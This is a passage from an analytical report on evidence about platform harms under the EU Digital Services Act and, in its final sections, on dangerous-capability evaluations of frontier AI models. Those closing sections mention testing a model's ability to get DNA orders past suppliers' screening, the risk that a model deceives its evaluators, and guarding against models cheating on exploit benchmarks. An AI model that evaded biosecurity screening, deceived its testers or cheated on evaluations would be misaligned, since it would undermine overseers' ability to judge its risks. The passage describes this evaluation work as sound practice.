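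The application failed on five of the seven criteria. It didn't prove that the applicants were eligible researchers or say enough about their commercial independence. It also fell short on data security, the need for the data and its time frame, and what the team would publish. Some of these failures were formal. The applicants worked full-time at two Dutch universities, but their proof wasn't in English or Irish, the languages the Irish regulator accepts. Goanta and Iamnitchi do not think the regulator acted unreasonably. They say they applied before much of the official guidance existed, and they now see Article 40(4) as a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

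AlgorithmWatch applied in the same week. *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* explains that AlgorithmWatch asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many read only Google's AI-generated summary. If the summaries keep readers away from news sites, they could threaten media pluralism, which is among the fundamental rights the DSA protects. Google has the data to measure this directly, while outsiders can only estimate it from their own traffic or from panels of volunteers.

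In September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" vetted access for this investigation. That seems to be a mistake. They link to AlgorithmWatch's October 2025 announcement, which describes a request and doesn't mention receiving any data. In mid-September, twelve days after their article appeared, Weller told the conference that regulators had not approved any applications under Article 40(4), according to Bruns. AlgorithmWatch had therefore almost certainly received nothing from Google by this route.

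Regulators' standard period for deciding on an application is 80 working days, which, counted from 19 May, ends around 10 September. By the time Weller spoke, they had therefore had the standard period to decide on all 49 applications counted in May. They must have refused applications, extended their deadlines or sent applicants back for more information. Weller said that regulators go through several rounds with researchers before they consider approval. Some of this may be ordinary caution with a new and sensitive procedure, but after more than ten months Article 40(4) had produced no evidence about any platform.

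### Donated data, test accounts and browser tools

EU data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and they can pass that copy to researchers. Donated data can show what a real person saw over months or years, including material in private or personalised feeds. Boutopoulou points out that the process is fragmented and mostly retrospective. It also depends on volunteers, who may differ from other users in the habits being studied.

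Volunteers can also install software that records their browsing. Chen, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2023) used this method with 1,181 Americans in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*. About 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Most of the viewers already held resentful views about race or gender, and many subscribed to the channels or followed links from elsewhere. People who didn't subscribe rarely got recommendations for such videos. A platform-wide prevalence figure would not show this pattern. But 0.6% of the sample is only about seven people, so the finding that viewing is concentrated is much firmer than any estimate of how those people behave.

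Researchers can create test accounts, control their watch history by having software watch chosen videos, and record what the platform recommends next. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak, Chhabra and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 such accounts and found that YouTube tended to recommend videos that matched an account's political slant.

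This doesn't settle whether the algorithm makes people's viewing more partisan, because people with partisan tastes would seek out such videos anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by having several bots replay a real user's viewing history. One bot then continued with the videos the user had actually chosen, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, viewing was less partisan for the bots that followed recommendations, particularly when the real user watched a lot of partisan videos. The two studies are compatible, because recommendations can match a user's politics and still be milder than what the user would have picked.

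In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to collect the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for 806 users in early 2023, along with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 46% of those the algorithm chose expressed hostility to an opposing group, compared with 38% of those in the chronological feed. This is good evidence that the algorithm affects what users see, but finding out whether the extra hostile posts change anyone's attitudes requires an experiment.

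### The election studies with Meta

The largest experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. Outside academics designed them with Meta's researchers and had the final say over the papers. Meta changed the feeds of users who had agreed to take part, and its staff handled the raw data. Three of the experiments ran for three months from late September 2020.

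*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared the normal feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, among 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but Facebook users saw less uncivil content. There was no detectable change in their political attitudes, including affective polarisation, which is the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one.

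In *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023), the same lead researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Participants then saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but were no less polarised.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment among 23,377 Facebook users that reduced politically like-minded sources' share of feed content from 54% to 36%. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed significantly, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects of about 0.12 standard deviations or more. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and most researchers would call an effect of 0.12 standard deviations small.

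In a fourth experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues (2024) paid 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to deactivate their accounts, either for the six weeks before the 2020 election or, as a control, for just one week. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* reports that six weeks away from Facebook reduced political participation, mostly online, but had no significant effect on polarisation or on belief that the election was legitimate.

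*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reported that deactivation improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, though this was an exploratory finding. Effects this small are very hard to detect without samples in the tens of thousands, which Meta made possible by recruiting people through its own apps.

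### The critique of the Meta studies

Around the election, Meta introduced emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, and some of them changed how Facebook ranked posts. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues, 2024) showed that these measures lowered misinformation in the normal feed by about a quarter during the study. The normal feed was the control condition in the chronological-feed experiment, so readers might have concluded that Facebook's usual algorithm reduces misinformation, when the study had partly tested a temporary version of it.

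The critique is serious for the findings on exposure. The comparison between feeds was correct for those months, but it may not apply to the algorithm that Facebook used before or afterwards. The critique is less serious for the findings on attitudes. Users were still randomly assigned to feeds, so the finding that switching had no detectable effect remains valid for that period. However, it doesn't show whether the algorithm polarises people when the emergency measures are off. The study of like-minded sources is less vulnerable because it measured the change in exposure it caused, and that change was large.

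The episode also shows how much depended on Meta, which decided when to change the ranking, while outsiders had to reconstruct the effect later from a separate dataset. Michael Wagner, a communication scholar who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, raised a broader version of this concern in *Independence by permission* (2023). He considered the research rigorous and found no sign that Meta had suppressed results. But the academics, unlike Meta's staff, often didn't know what data existed, which limited the questions they could think to ask. Wagner concluded that the arrangement shouldn't be a model for future research.

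### Experiments without the platform's help

Researchers can sometimes run experiments on social media feeds with the consent of users alone. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed as it loaded. A language model then identified posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, such as support for political violence.

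The team ran two experiments over ten days. In one, with 727 participants, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and left the feed unchanged for the rest. In the other, with 529 participants, it showed some people more of these posts. Participants rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made the ratings about 2.1 points warmer, and seeing more made them about 2.5 points colder. The researchers compare these shifts to roughly three years of change in the US as a whole.

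It may seem surprising that such a small study found an effect when Meta's much larger ones didn't. The standard error, which measures how much a result would vary by chance, is approximately:

standard error = *s* × √(2/*n*) × √(1 − *r*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of people's ratings, *n* is the number of people in each group, and *r* is the correlation between each person's ratings before and after. Suppose *s* is 20 points and *n* is 363. Without the earlier ratings, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, and chance could easily produce a 2-point difference. If *r* is 0.9, using the earlier ratings reduces the standard error to about 0.65 points, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large. People's feelings about parties are stable from week to week, so asking twice makes a small sample much more informative.

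If we assume the same spread of 20 points, the effect on X is about 0.1 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 or more, so they could have missed an effect of this size too. The two results therefore conflict less than they appear to. The experiments also changed exposure to different kinds of posts. Posts from like-minded sources include many holiday photos and mild opinions, whereas the X experiment targeted the most hostile political posts.

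The X study's browser extension worked only on desktop, so it couldn't change what people saw in the phone app. The study was also limited to partisans who saw a fair amount of political content, and ten days is too short to know whether the effect lasts.

A newer experiment ran for longer. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, didn't need software to change the feed, because X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In 2023 they paid 4,965 American users to stick to one or the other, chosen at random, for seven weeks. The effects depended on which feed people had used before:

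- Those who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably.
- Those who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed didn't move back.
- Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or which party people said they supported.

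The researchers attribute the difference to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed people more conservative activists, and some began to follow them. They still saw posts from those accounts after turning the algorithm off. If this is right, it offers another explanation for the null result in the chronological experiment on Facebook and Instagram. That experiment removed the algorithm for people who had used it for years, so much of any effect on their attitudes and networks might already have occurred.

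| Experiment | Who controlled the feed | Participants | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed (Guess and colleagues) | Meta | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Fewer like-minded sources (Nyhan and colleagues) | Meta | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | None detected; effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more ruled out |
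| Fewer or more hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | Researchers, through a browser extension | 1,256 on X | 10 days | 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 points colder towards the other party |
| Algorithm on or off (Gauthier and colleagues) | Users, through X's own setting | 4,965 on X | 7 weeks | Shift to conservative positions when switched on; none when switched off |

The experiments in the table differ in platform, year and treatment as well as in who ran them, so the table does not establish that working with a platform leads to null results. Studies of deactivation allow a closer comparison. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2020), working without Facebook's help, paid users to leave the platform for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation reduced an index of political polarisation by 0.16 standard deviations, mostly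 because people's views on issues became less divided. The later study with Meta had a sample more than ten times as large and found no significant effect on polarisation. Chance or the different elections could explain the difference in results as easily as Meta's involvement.

### Why good exposure data doesn't settle the cause

Even if a company gave researchers a complete record of who saw what, they would still disagree about the effects of that content. People choose whom to follow, and the algorithm uses those choices to select what to show them. Someone who sees a lot of hostile content and holds hostile views may have picked up the views from the feed, or may be shown the content because they already held those views. Researchers can adjust for age, party and past behaviour, but not for differences that weren't recorded.

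Random assignment solves that problem but leaves at least two others. First, an average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If hostile posts shifted the attitudes of 1% of users by a full standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations. None of the experiments above could detect an effect that small, but on a platform with 100 million users, a million people's views would have changed substantially. Second, the people most at risk may be unlikely to volunteer for a study.

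Users influence one another as well, which matters a great deal for a law about systemic risk. In a simplified form, a person's attitude might depend on exposure like this:

attitude = *a* + *b* × (own exposure) + *c* × (average exposure of everyone else)

An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people affects their own exposure but barely changes the average for everyone else, so it estimates only *b*, the effect of a person's own exposure. If a platform changes its ranking for everybody, the effect is *b* + *c*, where *c* is the effect of other people's exposure. *c* could be larger than *b*, because friends discuss what they have seen and politicians write posts that suit the algorithm, or it could be close to zero. Critics of the null results can reasonably say that the experiments left out the systemic part of the risk, but they need evidence other than small individual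 effects to show that *c* is large.

To estimate *c*, researchers would have to compare whole communities or countries with different versions of a feed. A browser extension can't change the feed for a whole community unless nearly everyone there installs it, but platforms can, and they constantly test changes on randomly chosen users. According to Bruns's account of Weller's talk, researchers have asked for the results of such tests under Article 40. If a company had introduced a change in some regions before others, researchers might be able to use the data to find effects on whole communities. But companies may have measured only clicks and time spent. Researchers would then also need survey, health or election data from the same places.

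## How the Commission judges the evidence in platforms' risk assessments

The Commission can fine a platform for a poor risk assessment without proving that the service injured anyone or changed anyone's mind, because Article 34 of the DSA requires companies to assess their risks diligently. Its decisions on the online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress and its preliminary findings on Meta are the best guide so far to what it accepts as evidence.

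### Presuming risk from size

A platform can't escape the duty by arguing that it is harmless. Amazon tried this when it asked the EU's General Court to annul the designation of its store as a very large platform, and the court dismissed the case in November 2025. The ruling, *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), shows how little evidence lawmakers need to presume a systemic risk.

Amazon argued that marketplaces can't create "systemic" risks because, unlike banks, they don't form a system in which one failure spreads to others. The court answered that the DSA covers risks to society that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, whether or not the companies are connected. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, agrees that reach and scale now matter more than connections between companies. But Stanescu argues that the DSA still resembles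 financial supervision in other ways, such as placing heavier duties on the largest companies and aiming to act before harm occurs.

Amazon also argued that nobody had shown that very large platforms endanger consumers, and that illegal products are more common on small marketplaces, which have less reputation to protect. The court pointed out that Amazon accepted that illegal products could appear on marketplaces and didn't dispute that some were in its own store. Amazon had no evidence for its claim that dangerous products spread no faster on a large platform. In any case, the court said, more people can buy those products on a platform with more users.

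The two sides were partly talking about different quantities. Amazon could be right about the rate of illegal purchases and still have the larger problem, because the number of people affected also depends on how many users a marketplace has. If 20% of users buy something illegal on a marketplace with a million users, that is 200,000 people, while 1% on a marketplace with 100 million users is a million people.

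The court asked only whether lawmakers' choice was "manifestly inappropriate", because they have broad discretion over complex social and economic questions. It didn't find that Amazon's store is especially risky. The Commission had considered judging each platform's social and economic effects, but thought this would take longer, cost more and create legal uncertainty. Amazon didn't dispute the extra time and cost. The presumption of systemic risk therefore rests on a user count, a plausible route to harm and some administrative convenience. That seems enough to justify making a company investigate, but it is almost no evidence of how large the risk is. According to eucrim's *GC*, a note on the case, Amazon still maintains that its store creates no systemic risk because it sells goods and doesn't spread opinions.

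### Temu and the mystery shoppers

Temu had about 93.7 million monthly users in the EU in 2024, as PPC Land's *EU hits Temu with €200M DSA fine over illegal product risk failures* reports, or roughly twice the threshold. The Commission designated it in May 2024, and it submitted a risk assessment that September. On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined it €200 million because of that assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults:

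- Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service.
- It seriously underestimated how often EU consumers are likely to encounter illegal products.
- It didn't properly examine how its design, including its recommender systems and its promotion programmes with influencers, could spread those products further.

The first fault explains much of the second, since an average for the whole sector can't show whether Temu is better or worse than its competitors. A passage from Temu's 2025 assessment has a similar weakness. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), where national regulators coordinate, quotes Temu as writing that some sellers outside the EU may not know EU product law and may list illegal goods by mistake. This is plausible, but without a rate nobody can test whether Temu has judged the size of the problem correctly.

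To measure the problem, the Commission had an independent testing organisation buy products as ordinary customers would and then check them, a method called mystery shopping. A "very high percentage" of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys posed medium to high risks, because they contained too much of some chemical or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Data from customs and from market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, also showed high failure rates in the categories they tested. The Commission also used Temu's own assessments, information from third parties and Temu's replies to two formal requests for information. The AI Office can also make such requests to model developers.

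A test like this can refute a low estimate with very few purchases. Suppose a company claims that at most 1% of its chargers are unsafe, and testers buy 20 at random and find 5 unsafe ones. If the claim were true, the chance of finding 5 or more would be less than one in 500,000. Twenty purchases would still be too few to settle whether the true rate is 10% or 40%.

This calculation assumes that the testers chose products at random. In its announcement, the Commission gave no percentages or sample sizes and didn't explain how the testers chose the products. If they picked the cheapest or most suspicious-looking chargers, their failure rate would overstate the rate for all chargers. Customs officers also tend to inspect goods they already suspect, so their data may be biased in the same way. Neither source can establish a failure rate for everything Temu sells, because clothes and kitchen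 tools may fail far less often than electrical goods and toys.

The Commission also concluded that consumers are "very likely" to encounter illegal items on Temu. This is a weaker claim than it may appear. If *p* is the share of listings that are illegal and a shopper looks at *n* listings chosen independently, then:

chance of encountering at least one illegal item = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

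With *p* at 1% and *n* at 200, the chance is about 87%. A shopper could therefore be very likely to encounter an illegal item on a site where 99% of listings are legal. The finding is still relevant to a law on the dissemination of illegal content, but it does not show that most of Temu's products are illegal.

Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit a plan for correcting its assessment. Outsiders can't repeat the Commission's test exactly without knowing how it chose the products, but anyone with a modest budget and a laboratory can run a similar one, as Temu could have done before it wrote its assessment.

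### AliExpress and its single metric

On 20 July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress, which had 193 million European users the year before, €550 million. The decision goes further than the one on Temu because the Commission found that AliExpress had failed both to assess its risks and to reduce them. In *Digital Services Act*, an article for the German technology site ComputerBase, Ernicke attributes €110 million of the fine to the assessment and €440 million to the inadequate countermeasures.

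Ernicke also writes that AliExpress relied on a single metric that covered only part of its moderation. The Commission's objection was slightly different. According to its press release, reproduced in translation as *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* on cde.ual.es, AliExpress used only one quantitative indicator, which didn't adequately measure whether moderation kept illegal products from appearing or from reappearing in similar forms. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) gives the same account. The problem was mainly that the metric measured the wrong thing, so more metrics of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

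The announcement doesn't identify the metric, but a common one, the share of illegal listings that a company eventually removes, shows how this can happen. If the number of illegal listings is stable, then:

illegal listings online = new illegal listings per week × average weeks online

The Commission found that illegal products on AliExpress, including unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics, stayed online for several weeks even after the company had detected them. Delays like this can leave many illegal products on sale even if the company eventually removes every one, for a removal rate of 100%. If sellers post 10,000 illegal listings a week and each stays up for three weeks, shoppers can find 30,000 at any moment. If sellers post the same goods again after each removal, the company will remove more listings without making the site any safer.

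The Commission reached other findings by comparing what AliExpress said about its safeguards with how they worked. AliExpress had overestimated how well its detection system performed and hadn't realistically weighed the number of human moderators against their workload. Some sellers deliberately put products in the wrong category to face easier checks, and too few staff were available to catch them. Shops that AliExpress had penalised for selling illegal goods could stay in business. Evidence like this doesn't require an estimate of how many products are illegal, because an assessment that gives full credit to a safeguard that is easy to get around is wrong at any level of risk.

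Tests by the Commission's staff also showed that AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products to consumers before removing them. This is good evidence that the recommender system contributed to exposure, which the company should have examined. It isn't enough to show amplification in the stricter sense, which would require a comparison:

amplification = illegal share of recommended products / illegal share of all products available

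A ratio above 1 would mean that the system shows illegal products more often than a random selection would, perhaps because they are cheap and popular, and a ratio below 1 would mean that it shows them less often. AliExpress has the data to calculate this ratio if it labels a random sample from each group.

AliExpress disputes the decision. It told the Associated Press that the fine was "disproportionate" and that it had invested substantial resources in risk assessment and product safety (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). It told Tech Policy Press that the fine ignored its "sound risk management framework" (*EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). Neither statement includes a different estimate of how many illegal products AliExpress sells. The company plans to appeal (DW, 2026), so a court may examine the Commission's tests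 more closely.

### Meta and children under 13

The case against Meta is at an earlier stage. In April 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Instagram and Facebook had failed to assess and reduce the risk of children under 13 using them, although Meta's own terms set 13 as the minimum age. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission calls Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" and says it contradicted extensive evidence from across the EU that roughly 10–12% of children under 13 use one or both services.

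Outsiders may have better evidence than Meta about how many children under 13 use its services. A ten-year-old who enters a false birth date appears in Meta's records as a teenager or an adult, so a count of registered users under 13 would be close to zero however many use the service. Surveys of children and parents avoid this problem, but some children may hide their use, and "accessing" a service could mean anything from a daily habit to an occasional look at a parent's account.

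The number of children using the services also depends on which ages the 11% covers. The EU has roughly four million children in each year of age, so the figure means about 1.8 million children if it covers those aged 9 to 12, and about 5.7 million if it covers everyone under 13, including babies. Either number is far too large for an assessment to leave out.

The Commission also tested Meta's safeguards directly. It found that children could enter a false birth date and Meta had no effective way to check it. Reaching the form for reporting an underage user took up to seven clicks, and Meta often didn't follow up properly on reports. As with AliExpress, anyone can repeat most of these tests by using the service.

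The evidence that use leads to harm is weaker. The Commission says Meta disregarded readily available scientific evidence that younger children are more vulnerable to harm from such services. That may well be right, but greater vulnerability doesn't establish how many children are harmed or how badly. To establish a breach of the duty to assess risks, the Commission only needs to show that Meta should have considered the evidence.

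All of these findings are preliminary. Meta has the right to examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission can change its conclusions. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. It is also still investigating whether the design of the two services encourages addictive behaviour in minors. A survey of users' ages can't settle that question, because it is about cause.

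### Why elections are harder

In all three cases, people outside the company could count instances of the problem. Testers bought chargers, Commission staff looked for illegal listings, and researchers asked families about children's use. There was also a fairly clear standard for what to count, either a product safety rule or a minimum age. The Commission's implicit test seems to be that a company can't rely on general statements if it could have measured its own service at reasonable cost or if good measurements already existed.

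How this test applies to elections and civic discourse is much less clear. A toy either meets the chemical limits or doesn't, but the DSA doesn't define civic discourse, and people disagree about what would damage it. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) points out that EU regulators also treat excessive removal of content as a possible threat to civic discourse. A social network that removes more political posts may therefore lower one risk and raise another, whereas a marketplace lowers its risk by removing more unsafe toys.

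Measuring the effect on votes is harder still. Imagine an election with 10 million voters and a winning margin of one percentage point, or 100,000 votes. A covert campaign could have decided the result by persuading 50,000 people, 0.5% of voters, to switch sides. To detect a difference of that size between two groups of voters, researchers would need approximately:

people per group = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

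Here *p* is the share who support a candidate, *d* is the difference to detect, and the constant 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 95% level. With *p* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.005, each group needs 160,000 people. If the campaign had reached only a tenth of voters, the effect among them would be five percentage points, and 1,600 people per group would be enough. But researchers would then need the platform's data on who saw the campaign, and would still have to separate its effect from people's existing leanings.

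The DSA doesn't require this much, because it also covers foreseeable effects. A regulator can ask whether a platform looked for networks of fake accounts, how many views those networks received and how quickly the platform acted against them. As in mystery shopping, it can also submit political advertisements that break the platform's rules and count how many the platform accepts. These tests would provide good evidence about safeguards and exposure, but they wouldn't show the effect on the election. A company could accept every result and still argue that the effect was negligible.

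The fines on Temu, AliExpress and X (the last partly over researcher access) didn't test how much proof the Commission would need for a claim about elections. Its case would probably be strongest if it concerned a specific safeguard that a platform had neglected. If the Commission had to prove that a platform changed an election result, it would almost certainly fail.

### The Board's reports on systemic risk

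The European Board for Digital Services has to publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. The first, published in November 2025, mostly summarised what companies and outside groups had already said in public, so it supplied little of the missing evidence on elections and other diffuse harms. Scott notes that regulators still depended on companies to point out potential problems.

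Watolla (2026), a researcher at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, criticises that first report in detail in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*. Watolla objects that readers usually can't tell which source supports which claim. For example, the report extends the category of civic discourse and elections to cover the treatment of public figures and disinformation during crises because "several" companies and civil society groups had reported such risks, but it doesn't name those companies and groups or explain the change. This is a serious flaw because readers can't distinguish a risk that one company measured from one that five groups merely suspect.

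Watolla also objects that the Board covers only risks that have already materialised and so neglects foreseeable ones, but this seems to be a misreading. The sentence Watolla cites says that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". The Board was declining to say which risks had led to actual harm, so readers learn that a risk exists but not whether or how often it has hurt anyone.

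The report also fails to compare companies' ratings. Most social media companies rate each risk twice, first as "inherent" risk, before any safeguards, and then as "residual" risk, with safeguards in place. Watolla found that Snapchat used a three-level scale for severity, Pinterest four and Meta five, while Google used none. Meta's ratings for 2024 were as follows, with higher tiers meaning greater risk:

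| Type of illegal content | Facebook, inherent → residual | Instagram, inherent → residual |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Hate speech | 4 → 2 | 4 → 2 |
| Intellectual property violations | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1 |

Three Facebook risks with very different inherent ratings all receive a residual rating of tier 2. That could reflect careful measurement or a habit of declaring the result acceptable, and the ratings alone can't show which. The inherent rating is especially hard to check because it describes Facebook without moderation, which nobody can observe. The residual rating is easier to test. For example, Meta could tie each tier to a range of prevalence, and outsiders could then compare the rating with the prevalence in a sample.

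The Board's second report, published in July 2026, covers 25 services and draws on a wider range of sources, including audits, national authorities and independent studies. It includes some risks that companies hadn't identified, but only if several independent experts had corroborated them. It also quotes some company assessments with page numbers. But many of its statements about illegal products still refer only to "providers" or "some CSOs" (civil society organisations), and the Board again declines to judge whether any company complied with the law.

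The reports are therefore useful for listing risks but provide weak confirmation of them. If a company reports a risk, the Board repeats it, and the company then cites the Board, the company's original report is still the only evidence. The Board expects later editions to have a stronger scientific basis as researchers obtain data under Article 40, though the route for non-public data had produced nothing by mid-September 2026.

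## Capability evaluations of AI models

Much of the evidence about frontier AI models comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do on set tasks. The Commission could test Temu's claims by buying chargers, but waiting for an outbreak to learn whether an AI model can help with a pathogen would be too dangerous. Capability evaluations measure the hazard, but not whether anyone would misuse the model or what harm would follow. Developers run most of these tests themselves before release and publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model.

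### From a threat to a verdict

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) is detailed enough for a reader to follow an evaluation from start to finish. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, but its approach to testing has changed little.

A capability evaluation starts by specifying a threat. Anthropic's safety policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. OpenAI calls its levels High and Critical, while Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has Tracked and Critical Capability Levels. Each company writes its own definitions, so "Critical" may not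 mean the same thing at OpenAI and Google.

Testing the whole route to a weapon would be dangerous and slow, so developers choose tasks that represent parts of it. For CB-1, Anthropic used two long planning tasks in virology, a set of virology questions with images, and a test of whether the model could get DNA orders past suppliers' safety checks. For CB-2, the company Dyno Therapeutics supplied difficult design problems, including one on RNA sequences. Experts also worked with the model and rated its help.

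The developer then decides which version of the model to test and what resources to give it. A model with safeguards may refuse a dangerous task that it could do, so Anthropic ran several weapons tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version that had no safeguards. The final version was tested on the RNA problem with a powerful processor, standard scientific software, two hours for running its tools and a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). It made eight attempts. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same problem to 57 people and told them to spend no more than two or three hours on it.

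For each test, Anthropic has a mark above which it considers the result notable:

| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Getting DNA orders past suppliers' checks | Meets every criterion for all 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
| RNA design and prediction | Average above the 75th percentile of human participants | Above it on both |

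Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may cross CB-1 and gave it the safeguards for models that do. It also concluded that the model doesn't cross CB-2, although it considers the model a match for the top performers in the US job market on the RNA problem. It based this conclusion mainly on the experts' judgments rather than the scores. The experts found that the model rarely had new ideas, made over-optimistic plans and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch. The biologists gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's.

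No score on these tests automatically puts a model over a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next system card, asks what higher score would have put the model over the CB-2 threshold. In that round, no plan that people produced with the model had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision. The question still matters, because outsiders who don't know the answer can check the scores but not the decision. Anthropic does give a number for research staff. It expects a model that could fully replace them to score at least 85% on CoBench, an internal test of diagnosing real engineering problems, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

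A numerical threshold can still be disputed. Anthropic also checks whether AI has made the company's own AI research progress at least twice as fast. According to Mowshowitz, the nonprofit METR, which tests frontier models, estimated in November 2026 that the speed-up at Anthropic was about 1.9 times and could be as high as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objects to that decision. Testing can't settle who bears the burden of proof, and the verdict depends on that when an estimate is this close to the threshold.

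### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for evaluations throughout a model's life, using methods that are at least state of the art unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

An appendix covers elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance out of it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the appendix as requiring testers to minimise the risk that they underestimate the model or that it deceives them. Their effort must match both what potential attackers could manage and how the company expects people to use the model. They might allow more computing time, add tools, improve the prompts or fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular kind of task).

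METR (2025) has turned the code into a template that companies can adapt. The template sets trigger points for lighter and fuller evaluations during development and after release. It requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have both internal validity (the result is correct for the test itself) and external validity (the result holds outside the test). It also includes safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. The margins matter when a model scores close to a threshold, as Mythos 5.1 did with 0.81 against a threshold of 0.80.

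These are rules for conducting a test well. The company still largely chooses the tasks and thresholds, much as platforms choose how to assess their own risks under the DSA.

### What a failed test can rule out

If a model completes a task without cheating, it has the ability to do that task. ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in browser software, guards against cheating by rerunning solutions under randomised conditions, so a model can't pass by copying in a leaked value. A model's failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it shows only that this version of the model, with these tools and prompts, didn't display the ability on this test.

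Repeated failures do set a limit. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* independent attempts, then:

chance of no successes = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The highest success rate still compatible with *n* failures, at the 95% level, is the *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 4.9%. An attacker with a tool that works 4.9% of the time would have a better than 99% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. To lower the limit to 0.1%, testers would need to see about 3,000 failures in a row.

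The attempts also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the 60 attempts are 10 tries at each of six tasks, and the model either can or can't do a given task. The extra tries add almost no information, so the limit is about 39%, the same as for six failed attempts. That limit also applies only to tasks like those six, so a model that fails every question about one virus might do well on questions about another.

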